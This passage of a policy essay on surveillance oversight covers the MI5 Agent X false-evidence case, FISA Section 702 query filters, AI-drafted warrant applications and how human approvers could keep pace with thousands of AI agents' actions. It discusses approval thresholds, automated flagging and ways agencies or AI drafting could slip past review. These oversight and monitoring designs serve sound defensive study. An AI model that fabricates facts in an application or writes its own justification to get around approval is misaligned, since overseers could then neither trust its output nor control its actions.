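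In January 2022 the attorney general asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X. An MI5 deputy director signed a statement that falsely said MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's status. The statement was central to deciding how much of the case the court would hear in secret, though it did not settle whether the BBC could name X. MI5 relied on the same statement when Beth brought a case in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, and again when she challenged one of the tribunal's rulings.

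IPCO nearly discovered the truth. According to Carr and colleagues, its inspectors found a record in August 2022 that authorized the head of communications to confirm X's status. Their draft report of February 2023 said he had confirmed it, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner still believed this in December 2023. MI5 denied it, and IPCO's final report in March 2024 accepted the denial. The security-cleared lawyers who represented the BBC's interests in closed hearings had similar suspicions and received a similar denial. The truth emerged only because De Simone had kept notes and recordings.

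This suggests that access to an agency's files may not be enough to keep it honest. IPCO's inspectors drew the correct conclusion from the right document, then abandoned it when the agency contradicted them. An auditor of AI taskings should be able to question the officials involved separately and under oath, and should treat an agency's denial as another claim to test.

MI5's own inquiries, one internal and one by an outside lawyer, both blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. Neither had asked De Simone for his account before reaching that conclusion. Carr and colleagues refused to rely on the inquiries' findings, and in September 2025 the prime minister ordered a new investigation. Deputy Commissioner Sir John Goldring led it, according to IPCO's *Agent X Investigation*.

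Goldring's report, published in July 2026, was much harsher. IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?* says he found that the head of communications "repeatedly told lies". His successor misled colleagues and effectively shut down the team that handled X when its members tried to warn that MI5 had broken its policy. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) adds that MI5's lawyers never explained the duty of candour to the people whose information went into the witness statements, because they assumed everyone already understood it.

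MI5 told the High Court that it accepted the findings "without reservation", according to JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*. MI5 has begun a large programme of changes under IPCO's supervision. Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that the home secretary promised tighter oversight. It is too early for either to show results.

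Nobody has faced a legal penalty. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, though it left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). One of the court's reasons was that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism. In *Spies and judges*, Green answers that courts regularly fine water companies, even though the companies could have spent the money on preventing pollution. He accepts that the judges could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, some of which are in dispute, but he doubts that prosecutors will see the public interest differently from the court.

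Green is probably right about the prosecutors, and the outcome weakens the deterrent for the next official tempted to lie. An approver of AI taskings could impose a milder penalty without a prosecution. If a unit misled it, the approver could demand original documents and live witnesses with every application from that unit for the next year. That would take up the agency's time without blocking an operation the public needs.

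### What the approver is not told

In another British case, MI5's failures did affect warrants. MI5 had stored intercepted material on systems that did not reliably delete it when the law required, and it knew of the problem for years before telling IPCO. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully and that the home secretary had approved warrants without making adequate inquiries.

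The Foreign Office openly refused to give documents to IPCO. In November 2023, IPCO inspected authorizations for overseas activity that would otherwise be unlawful, and asked for documents cited in the applications. In July 2024 the foreign secretary refused, saying that the documents were outside IPCO's remit and that a summary of his conclusions was enough. No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. His successor released the documents that September, after the Commissioner made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure.

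IPCO won the argument that it, not the agency, decides which documents are relevant. But the dispute took ten months, and the inspectors were reviewing decisions a minister had already made. When an approver reviews a tasking in advance, the rule should be simpler. The tasking should not start until the approver can read every document the application cites.

Applicants can also leave out something important because nobody has told them to include it. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can obtain stored data directly from American companies. An ordinary interception warrant might cover six months of future messages, but some American companies can hand over several years of old ones. IPCO thought MI5 was giving this difference too little thought, and MI5 disagreed about what the law required commissioners to consider. IPCO ended the debate by requiring every agency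 to state the period that a request for stored data covers. An application form for AI taskings could require similar details, such as how far back the system will search and how many people's records it will open.

These cases went wrong for different reasons, and a check that works on one may miss another.

| Cause | Example | A check that might work |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The FBI left out Page's help to another agency | Someone searches the agency's files for evidence against the request |
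| Stale facts | The FBI repeated allegations after an interview had undercut them | The applicant rechecks every claim at each renewal |
| Confirmation bias | MI5's investigators had already decided that their witnesses were honest when new evidence arrived | A reviewer who did not work on the case starts again |
| Poor knowledge of the system | Nobody at the NSA fully understood its phone-records system | Independent engineers test what the system does |
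| Lying | MI5's head of communications gave a false account of his calls | An auditor questions witnesses separately and compares their accounts with original records |

### A document for every claim

The FBI's main safeguard against false statements is a source file, often called a Woods file after the lawyer who devised the procedure. For each factual claim in a FISA application, the agent must put a supporting document in the file, and a supervisor checks the claims against the documents. If the interior ministry wrote that "A discussed attacking the police on 3 May", its file would need the informant's report of that conversation. A reviewer might notice that the person in the report was "a friend of A", not A.

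The FBI already had this procedure when it applied to monitor Page. The inspector general then examined a sample of other applications and found that some source files were missing and others did not support what the FBI had told the court. The Justice Department replied that very few of the errors would have affected a judge's decision. That may well be right, since a misspelt name or a wrong date seldom changes whether there is probable cause. But the files are supposed to show which errors are serious, and staff who let small mistakes through may also be letting large ones through.

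A perfect source file would not have exposed the most important omissions about Page, because the file documents only the claims the agent chose to make. The FBI has since revised its forms to ask agents for information that might undermine probable cause. This is an improvement, but the FBI still relies on the person who wants the surveillance to provide that information.

More careful checking can also make an agency look worse. MI5 reported 113 errors involving bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43 the year before. IPCO attributes the rise to closer audits of the reasons staff recorded for examining the data, and says most of the errors were typing mistakes. An approver who punished agencies for every reported error would discourage the audits that find them.

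### When an AI drafts the application

Some American police forces already use software, such as Axon's Draft One, to write first drafts of reports from body-camera audio. Warrant applications are a natural next step, because much of a typical application summarizes a case file in a standard form. AI could make some applications more candid, since it can read a whole case file that a tired agent might skim. But it would also remove some of the signs that judges use to spot a weak case.

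One such sign is a missing explanation, like those that led British commissioners to refuse thematic hacking warrants in 2019. A language model that had learned from successful applications could fill the gap in seconds with an explanation that had satisfied judges before. The explanation might be plausible even if the police had a different reason, or none at all. The commissioner would then lose a useful clue that nobody had thought the matter through.

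Invented facts are a more familiar problem, and small ones are more dangerous here than wild ones. A supervisor would probably notice an informant who does not exist, but could more easily miss a summary that shortens "three organizers discussed attacking the police" to "organizers discussed attacking the police". The shorter version seems to justify searching all 40.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. Suppose an application contains 60 factual claims and the AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 45 percent of applications will have at least one. Reducing that to 6 percent would require 99.9 percent accuracy on each claim.

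AI drafting also makes it harder to say whose statement the judge is reading. Something similar happened in the Agent X case without any AI. The head of communications told his successor that he "thought he had not" confirmed X's status. The successor reassured colleagues, and the deputy director then signed a flat statement that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied it. The claim became more certain as it was passed on, although nobody had added evidence. A series of AI summaries could drop the words "thought he had not" just as easily, and no official would remember deciding to remove them.

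### Checking the draft by machine

Margulies proposed in 2021 that the government use machine learning to evaluate draft FISA applications. A modern version could automate much of the work on a source file. One program would split the draft into claims and link each to the document behind it. A second would read that document and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. An official would then examine every claim not marked as supported, along with a random sample of the rest to catch any the program had marked wrongly.

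If this check caught nine errors in ten, the share of faulty applications in the example above would fall from 45 percent to about 6 percent. The gain would be smaller if the same model wrote and checked the draft, because it might misread an ambiguous report the same way both times. So the checker should be a different model, and inspectors should plant false claims in test drafts to measure how many errors it catches.

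The system should also search the rest of the case file for evidence against the request, which an ordinary source file does not require. According to IPCO, Agent X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. A program comparing MI5's statement with that file could have flagged the contradiction before anyone signed.

But people inside MI5 did raise the alarm, and a senior officer shut them down. Officials could ignore a warning on a screen even more easily. The approver should therefore receive the checker's full report directly, including every warning the agency overruled and its reason for each. No program can find an unrecorded conversation, though, or tell whether an informant is lying.

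### Who should swear to it

An AI system cannot usefully swear to anything, because a court cannot punish it for lying. The company that built it can vouch for how the model performed in tests but knows nothing about the informant. An agency head has the authority to answer for the application but probably not the time to check 60 claims.

The agent in charge of the case is the obvious person to sign the statement, but may know only some of the facts. The deputy director who signed MI5's statement had worked there for 18 years and was still passing on other people's recollections. Carr and colleagues set out rules for this problem. The person with the most direct knowledge should normally give the evidence. If someone else signs, they must name each source, state how confident that source is, and disclose whether anyone has tested the sources' accounts. The sources must also read and confirm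 the passages that rely on them.

These rules would suit AI drafts. In the ministry's case, the officer who handles the informant would confirm the passage about the three men, including the informant's record of inventing stories. An engineer would confirm which version of the system the ministry planned to use and how often it matched the wrong people. The agent in charge would swear to the whole application and state that someone had searched the file for evidence against it. If the application later proved false, the court would know whom to question about each part.

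Carr and colleagues accept that this makes more work for officials, but they expect people to be more careful when they have to confirm their own words. Officials may still click "confirm" on AI text as casually as they accept a website's terms. Requiring them to open the source document first would help a little, as would random interviews in which the approver asks an officer to explain a passage without looking at the draft.

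Some of these people may already be breaking English law. Carr and colleagues thought it at least arguable that someone who supplies information for a witness statement without honestly believing it is in contempt of court. They cited *Ayinde*, another 2025 ruling, about lawyers who cited non-existent cases in court papers. One of them had relied on research that his client had done partly with AI tools. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators, who can end a lawyer's career, rather than begin contempt proceedings. Most intelligence officers have no such regulator, so a statute on AI taskings should make it an offence to sign an AI-drafted application without checking it.

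The agency should also keep the AI's first draft and the officer's instructions to it, because the final text might not show whether the officer was trying to be candid. An officer who typed "make the threat sound more serious" might end up with much the same text as one who typed "summarize the evidence for and against."

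## What stops approved outputs from being reused for something else?

The main protections against reuse under Section 702 are its minimization and querying rules, which limit what agencies can keep, share and search for. Without these limits, an agency could more easily misuse data it had collected for a good reason. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches of foreign-intelligence data for information about protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

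### One email, from collection to deletion

Suppose Maria, a dockworker in Seattle who organizes protests, emails a Dutch union official about a boycott of arms shipments and mentions her father's cancer. The NSA has made the official a target because he often talks to foreign ministers, so an American email company hands over his messages, including hers. No judge considered Maria, and the collection of her email is called "incidental" because nobody targeted her.

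Her email goes into a database of raw messages. Four agencies can hold raw Section 702 data: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. The FBI receives material on only about 3 percent of targets (Joel 2026, *A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries*), so its agents may never be able to find the email.

If the Dutch official is among that 3 percent, an FBI agent might search for Maria's address. The agent must get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval, write down specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence, and keep the search narrow. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 (RISAA) also bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Searches for politicians, journalists and prominent members of political organizations need the deputy director's approval, but searches for ordinary protesters do not.

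An analyst who reports on the boycott would normally leave out Maria's name, but can include it if readers need it or if the email is evidence of a crime. The analyst should also delete irrelevant details about Americans, such as the illness of Maria's father. But someone has to read the email to know what is irrelevant, and an unread email stays in the database until its retention period ends.

The querying rules cover only raw data, so they don't apply to a later search of an analyst's finished report. If an AI system summarized millions of raw messages and officials treated the summaries as finished reports, they could search a great deal of information without following those rules.

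### The searches the FBI counted

The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives these figures for FBI searches about Americans:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The reporting years don't exactly match calendar years. The 2025 count runs from December 2024 to November 2025, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year*.

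The FBI tightened its own rules in 2021 and 2022, before Congress acted. An internal audit afterward found that 96 percent of searches followed the rules, up 14 percentage points, according to HSToday. Officials credit RISAA for much of the steep fall in searches in 2024. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, also thinks the reforms deterred unnecessary searches. But its staff worry that agents may now avoid proper searches too, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

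In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6 percent of FBI searches complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. At that rate, about 100 of the searches in the 2025 count would have broken them. The inspector general also found that the FBI's audit office was understaffed and that the bureau was folding it into another division, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The review covered only one year, and Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the inspector general could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

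These compliance rates cover only searches that the FBI recorded. The bureau also had a way to find Americans' messages without recording a search.

### Choosing a name from a menu

A declassified FISA court document from 2025 describes an FBI tool called the Advanced Filter Function. After searching for the Dutch official's messages, an agent could use a drop-down menu to narrow the results to one of the people in contact with him. Choosing Maria's address would bring up the same email as typing it into a new search. But the FBI did not treat the choice as a search, so it did not count these uses of the filter or require written reasons and approval for them.

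Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024 and concluded that choosing a name from its menu was a search of raw data. By then the government lacked the records to check whether those searches had followed the rules, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The drop from 57,094 searches to 5,518 might partly reflect agents choosing names from the menu instead of typing them, but without records nobody can tell how many did.

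The government has not published the court's next ruling, of 17 March 2026, so much less is certain about it. The New York Times reported that the judge treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that American, and ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters. A Nextgov/FCW source confirmed that the judge had objected to filters at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, but the outlet could not confirm the reasoning or the order to rebuild them. Official talking points it obtained say only that some technical capabilities "could present deficiencies" and that the government had until 16 April to fix them or appeal.

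The Brennan Center infers from press reports that the FBI moved to a similar filter after switching off the first, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The privacy board's staff say the FBI now records and restricts use of the filter as if it were several separate searches. The two accounts may describe different tools or different dates, and the published ruling would probably show which.

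The judge still approved another year of collection, according to three people who spoke to Bloomberg Government. Stopping a programme with about 350,000 foreign targets because of a faulty menu would have been drastic. But rebuilding the filters does not help people whose messages agents have already read, and missing records would make those people hard to identify. Whoever approves AI taskings should therefore be able to suspend one tool while the rest of a programme continues.

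The Justice Department appealed, according to the Times, but no outcome is public. The law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to release the opinion or an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline passed without a release. By mid-May, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had already asked for the opinion to inform the debate on renewing Section 702.

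On 26 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the director of national intelligence and the attorney general, saying that the opinion documented "serious abuses" and suggesting that the administration was hiding it to secure a renewal. They asked for its release, and for the names of those responsible for the delay, by 6 November. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November, and no release had been reported by early December. The appeal or the need to protect technical details might explain some of the delay, but neither fully explains the lack of even a summary.

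### Should a judge approve each search?

Supporters of a warrant rule argue that the FBI would need a judge's order to collect Maria's messages directly, so it shouldn't be able to avoid one by searching the mail of the foreigners she writes to. The Brennan Center also cites the filters as evidence that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves.

Opponents reply that the government collected the messages lawfully and that RISAA already regulates searches. Matt Olsen, then a senior Justice Department official, told Congress in 2023 that getting a court order can take weeks and agents often search before they know enough to show probable cause. The privacy board's staff learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that searches about Americans had helped stop.

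The courts also disagree. A federal appeals court in New York reasoned in 2019 that each search of stored messages must be reasonable on its own, and suggested that some might need a warrant. A New York court later ruled that the FBI had searched improperly, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025). The FISA court, by contrast, holds that the targeting, minimization and querying rules together make the searches reasonable.

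*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, sides with the FISA court. It argues that a phone can reveal someone's whole life, while this database holds only what a person exchanged with foreign targets. This distinction is fair for Maria's one email but weaker for an American who writes to a targeted relative abroad every day.

Joel, a former civil liberties officer for the US intelligence agencies, points out that a warrant rule could also lead to more surveillance of some people. If agents had to prove that someone was a foreign agent before reading one email, they might as well apply for a traditional order, which would give them access to all of that person's messages.

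Congress has several proposals to choose from:

| Proposal | Who approves a search about an American | What the approver must find |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | FBI supervisor or lawyer | The search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence |
| Bill the House passed in April | FBI lawyer | The same |
| Representative Himes's bill | FISA court, before the FBI reads the results | The results are reasonably likely to include foreign intelligence |
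| Joel's proposal | FISA court for sensitive searches, FBI for the rest | The current standard |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | FISA court, with exceptions such as emergencies | Probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power |

Joel would require advance court approval only for "sensitive" searches, and would add people engaged in protest to the politicians and journalists already in that category. The FBI could not justify a search solely by someone's protest activity. The court could also inspect the FBI's reasons for other searches, and temporarily require advance approval for more kinds of search if the FBI kept breaking the rules. As a precedent, he cites the last years of the NSA's phone-records programme, when the court applied a standard below probable cause in reviewing searches of data the government already held.

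The FBI made 839 sensitive searches in 2025, up from 227 the year before, and did not give the privacy board a detailed explanation for the increase. If these searches had needed court approval, the court would have had to decide three or four each working day, plus those about protesters. That seems manageable, and a judge would review the searches where political abuse is most likely.

The main weakness of Joel's plan is that the FBI would still decide which searches were sensitive. If an agent recorded Maria as a "shipping contact" instead of a protest organizer, the judge would never see the request. Regular inspection of random files could catch some of these cases. Requiring a warrant for every search would avoid this problem, but neither rule would help if agents could choose a name from a menu without it counting as a "search". Congress should define "search" first. Elizabeth Goitein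 of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that the definition should cover any search made to find or access information about Americans, however the agency retrieves it.

### When software reads the messages first

AI makes a "query" harder to define, because software can examine every message before anyone asks a question. The FISA court began to address this in 2023, when it approved new NSA rules that exclude "processing" from the definition. Processing includes any automatic step to identify, label or organize raw messages. A step no longer counts as processing if it shows information to a person, or if the agency uses the information without anyone looking at it.

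In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to a classified CIA system that analyzes messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst makes a proper query. The Texas Law Review note suggests that the system resembles a search engine with a large language model, which can match messages by meaning as well as by exact words. That is an educated guess, because the government redacted the technical details.

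The note proposes "human observability" as the dividing line. Information that stays inside a system harms nobody's privacy, but the law should apply once an automatic step makes it observable outside, even if no official reads a message. The court's example was software that puts an American on a no-fly list. The traveller can't board the plane, and that effect is observable even if the system's reasoning is hidden.

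Under this test, the interior ministry's AI could read every message overnight and label 40 people as protest organizers without making a query. Opening the list would count as a query, and so would letting the system flag those people's passports, because border officers would act on the result.

The test has practical advantages. If every automatic scan needed approval, an agency couldn't translate messages or check attachments for viruses. Software might also set aside irrelevant private messages before an analyst sees them. But the test doesn't account for how much preparation changes a later search. An official looking for the organizers would have to read thousands of unlabeled messages, but labels let the official get all 40 names in a second, which makes looking much more tempting. The approver should therefore control which labels a system can create, even while the labels stay inside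 the system.

The note also argues that current AI probably cannot make queries alone, because the rules require a factual reason before the search. This barrier may not last, since an AI agent with access to an investigation's case file could write a specific reason without opening the raw database, much as a human agent does. Requiring a named official to approve each query would be more durable.

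### What remains after deletion

Deleting Maria's email removes one copy of the information in it. If an AI system has already used the email in a summary of labour unrest, the summary may still describe her as a leader of the boycott. An agency can find and correct that description if the system recorded which messages each sentence came from. Otherwise, someone has to search for every document that might mention her.

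A risk score is harder to correct. Suppose the email raised Maria's score from 62 to 91, and the ministry automatically examines the travel records of anyone above 90. Deleting the email does not lower the score unless the system recalculates it. After a recalculation, the ministry still has the travel records, so a deletion rule must also cover data the ministry collected because of the score.

Training on the email can slightly change many of a model's internal values without leaving a copy of the email in the model. The model might repeat an unusual phrase from it, or become a little better at recognizing people like Maria. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the email, which can be very expensive. There are cheaper "unlearning" methods, but engineers find it difficult to prove that nothing remains. A ban on training with such data is much easier to enforce before training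 begins.

Britain changed its dataset rules in 2024 partly to make it easier for intelligence agencies to train machine learning models. A lighter regime lets them use large public collections in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as online encyclopedias and news archives. The government argued that training differs from ordinary surveillance because the agencies aren't looking for anyone in the data. For example, a model might learn to recognize weapons from thousands of photographs without anyone caring who took them.

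That argument is good for weapons but less convincing for a model that learns from private messages to recognize protest organizers. The British rules define a bulk personal dataset as a set of information, including personal data, that an agency keeps for analysis. A trained model does not obviously fit that definition, so an agency that deleted the dataset when its warrant ended could perhaps keep using what the model had learned.

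In April 2026, Senator Schiff introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, *S. 4402* (2026), that would at least give outsiders information about such systems. It would require a report on every AI system with access to raw FISA data, including who built it and what data trained it. Before giving a new system access, the government would have to notify congressional committees and the presiding judges of the FISA court and its appeals court. The notice would have to include an assessment of whether the use would be legal.

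The bill would require advance notice of a new system but not the judges' consent, so they could not block it. The notice would cover the system's function and access to data, but not necessarily its training data, so an agency could comply and still train a model on Maria's email. The bill would be more useful if the notice also stated whether the system would learn from raw messages, and if access depended on the court's approval.

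### Reuse rules for the protest

The narrow order for Saturday's protest limited whose records the ministry could search, but not what it could do with the results on Monday. The judge could add these rules:

> The ministry may use the results only to prevent violence at Saturday's protest. Typing a name, choosing one from a menu, ranking people and asking another AI system about them all count as searches. The ministry must record each search and get a new order for any search this order does not allow. The system may not label people as organizers, members or supporters of a protest. The ministry may give a name to another agency only to prevent death or serious injury, and must tell the court within a day. Nobody may train a model on the messages or anything made from them. The system must record the source of every summary and score. Thirty days after the protest, the ministry must delete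 the messages, everything made from them and any data it collected because of them, except specific items a court orders it to keep for a trial. An inspector outside the ministry keeps the search records under seal for five years.

Suppose the tax office asks for the names of everyone who paid for the protesters' coaches. The first and fourth rules forbid the ministry from answering. If an official instead asks the system to rank the suspects' contacts by how often they wrote, the second rule counts that as a new search, even though the official has named nobody.

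A drawback of the fourth rule is that the ministry can't tell the police if the messages reveal a burglary, whereas American agencies can share evidence of a crime under their minimization rules. The stricter rule is still better in the case of a protest, because a ministry that could pass on evidence of any offence would have a reason to search its opponents' messages until it found one.

The exception for trials is necessary because a deleted message might have proved a defendant innocent, but exceptions can grow. The FBI recorded 17 searches for evidence to give criminal defendants in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Goitein told The American Prospect that either the FBI has become much more diligent about defendants' rights or agents are misusing the category. Under the sixth rule, the ministry could not invoke the exception on its own. A defendant or prosecutor would have to ask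 a court to preserve particular messages, and the ministry would delete the rest on time.

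## Can human approvers keep pace with AI?

Every rule that sends officials back to a judge takes some of that judge's time. IPCO authorized more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024. Nearly all were requests for communications data, such as call records, and trained staff decide most of these. The Judicial Commissioners considered about 7,200 requests for warrants and similar permissions.

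The staff's workload has grown quickly. IPCO received 226,383 applications for communications data in 2020 and 329,098 in 2024, an increase of 45 percent. (Elsewhere, its annual report gives the increase as 31.5 percent, which does not match the report's yearly counts.) In 2025, IPCO received 349,097 applications and authorized 316,961, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

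The Home Secretary allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before. In October 2024, IPCO went from 15 commissioners working 90 days a year to 13 working 80 days, which cut the judges' total time by 23 percent. IPCO says this did not reduce the service, and the number of warrant applications had been fairly steady since 2022. But it warns that further cuts could mean shallower inspections or slower answers to the police.

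The commissioners also carried out 3,265 extra reviews in 2024 under the data agreement with the United States. At the new staffing level, the same workload would leave them an average of 48 minutes for each request or review, even if they did nothing else.

The FISA court's 11 judges received 257 surveillance and search applications in 2025, about 23 each, while each of 13 British commissioners would have about 555 requests a year. The American judges also hear ordinary cases in their own courts and review the Section 702 programmes, so the comparison understates their workload.

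There is no obvious sign that British staff have started approving requests without proper scrutiny. They returned 9 percent of communications-data applications for more work in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2020. Like a refusal rate, though, this figure does not measure how many bad applications they missed.

### When officials can act first

Both countries let officials begin surveillance before a judge has approved it. In an urgent British case, the minister can issue the warrant alone. Under section 24 of the Investigatory Powers Act, a Judicial Commissioner must then decide whether to approve the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner may also order the agency to destroy what it collected or limit how it uses the material.

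In the United States, the attorney general can authorize emergency surveillance of an individual target if there is no time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The attorney general must tell a FISA judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop. The government then generally cannot use the material as evidence, nor can it use or share what it learned about Americans without their consent. The attorney general can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. These limits apply automatically, whereas in Britain much depends on what the commissioner orders.

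Urgent warrants are fairly common. In 2024, IPCO counted 264 urgent warrants among 3,058 for targeted interception and 565 among 3,028 for targeted hacking (nearly one in five).

Suppose the interior ministry got an urgent warrant on Friday to search records for the organizers of Saturday's protest. The commissioner could lawfully wait until Wednesday to rule on it. Human analysts might still be searching the records then, in which case a refusal would prevent some of the intrusion. An AI system could finish on Friday evening, and officials would still know the organizers' names even if the list were destroyed on Wednesday.

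An emergency rule for AI should therefore limit what the system does before approval, as well as how long it runs. It might let the ministry copy messages that could disappear but not open them until an on-call judge agrees. IPCO's staff aim to answer the most urgent communications-data requests within six working hours, so it seems possible for judges to do the same if emergencies are few. If an attack might be an hour away, officials would still need to look immediately, but the rule could cap how many people's records they open.

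Quicker approval would not prevent the mistakes people make in a hurry. IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors in 2024, and five involved police trying to find someone who might be in danger. Officers went to the wrong address in one case because a staff member chose the wrong time zone, and in another because someone wrote down one wrong digit of a suicidal caller's number. IPCO concluded that none of the nine errors had caused serious harm. A judge would probably have missed the wrong digit too, but a program that compared the request with the original call record could have caught it.

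### A thousand agents

Suppose a government department runs 1,000 AI agents. Each takes ten consequential actions a day, such as opening someone's private records or freezing a payment, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to review each action. Reviewing everything would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

| Share of actions needing approval | Files a day | Hours of review | Reviewers on duty |
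|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 625 |
| One in ten | 1,000 | 500 | 63 |
| One in a hundred | 100 | 50 | 7 |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The inputs are guesses, but changing the reading time affects the result much less than changing the share. Even if reading took only 15 minutes, the first row would require more than 300 reviewers.

Even the ten files a day in the last row are a substantial workload for judges. They add up to 3,650 a year from only one department, about half the number IPCO's commissioners considered in 2024.

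### Who decides what needs approval?

The table assumes that somebody has already picked out the right ten actions. British experience suggests that it should not be the agency. Police and other authorities grade the urgency of their own communications-data requests, and the grade determines how soon IPCO's staff should answer:

- Priority 2, the most urgent that the staff handle, within six working hours
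- Priority 3, by the end of the next working day
- Priority 4, by the end of the sixth working day

The share of requests graded Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 percent. IPCO found that the increase delayed routine requests and that some authorities were misusing the grade. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18 percent by November. Misusing the grade got these authorities only a faster answer, but an agency that could label its AI's actions "no approval needed" would avoid review altogether, so it would have a much stronger reason to misuse the label.

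No official could sort 10,000 actions a day by hand, so software would have to do it. Suppose ten of them need approval, and the software catches nine but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Reviewers would receive about 109 files a day, about 100 of which did not need approval, and one action that did need it would go ahead without it.

An inspector who checked 20 random unflagged actions a day would need more than a year, on average, to find one that the software should have flagged. Checking the actions that the software nearly flagged should work better, provided that most of the actions it misses are ones it nearly flagged.

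The approver should set the software's threshold for requesting approval, because an agency could reduce its paperwork by raising that threshold. Some actions should also need approval whatever the software concludes. If the law said no agent could open a protest organizer's messages without an order, the system would not have to estimate how dangerous opening them was. Fixed rules will sometimes send a judge a trivial case, but an outsider can check whether the agency followed them.

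### Thirty-seven seconds each

If 13 people, the number of commissioners at IPCO, worked full time on all 10,000 actions, they would have 37 seconds for each. Reviewers have reportedly approved much more serious decisions in less time.

In April 2024, Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, on an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

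The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check the officers' account against the military's records. Parts of both accounts could be true, because the military could require analysts to examine each target independently without giving them time to do it.

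More time would not solve the whole problem. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured this in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 breast scans for signs of cancer. For each scan, they were shown a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of these ratings were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

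Judges reading legal files may be more or less suggestible than doctors looking at scans. But experience clearly did not make the radiologists immune to suggestion, so lawmakers should not assume that it will protect senior judges. A judge who receives 109 files a day, 100 of them harmless, would also approve files so often that approval could become a habit.

A statute could set a minimum reading time, but a judge could leave a file open without reading it. A daily limit on files per judge would be harder to evade, and mixing flawed test applications in with the real ones would show whether judges were still reading carefully.

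### Reducing the load

Britain already sorts requests by risk. Staff decide most communications-data requests, but before a police officer can stay undercover beyond a year, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects the operation and writes a report, and a commissioner then decides. These renewals rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten a month in 2024, so even the most thorough form of review can become a burden.

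The weakness of sorting is that small intrusions add up. A list of one person's contacts might seem minor, but 40 such lists could map a protest movement. If the ministry asked for them one at a time, every request might go to a junior reviewer. The rules should require requests about the same event to be counted together and sent to a judge once they pass a certain number.

**Approving plans.** A judge could approve a group of agents' plan for the next week instead of examining every step. If the department organized its 1,000 agents into ten teams, the judges would receive ten plans a week, each covering 7,000 actions. Four full-time reviewers would be enough to spend 16 hours on each plan.

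Canada shows that an approver with few files can read them closely. Its Intelligence Commissioner, who mostly reviews broad authorizations, issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year since the office began. Those decisions contained 33 remarks on legal or factual concerns, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026). He approved one authorization only in part, because the minister had not explained how a new class of otherwise unlawful acts would respect legal limits or affect institutions such as universities and the press.

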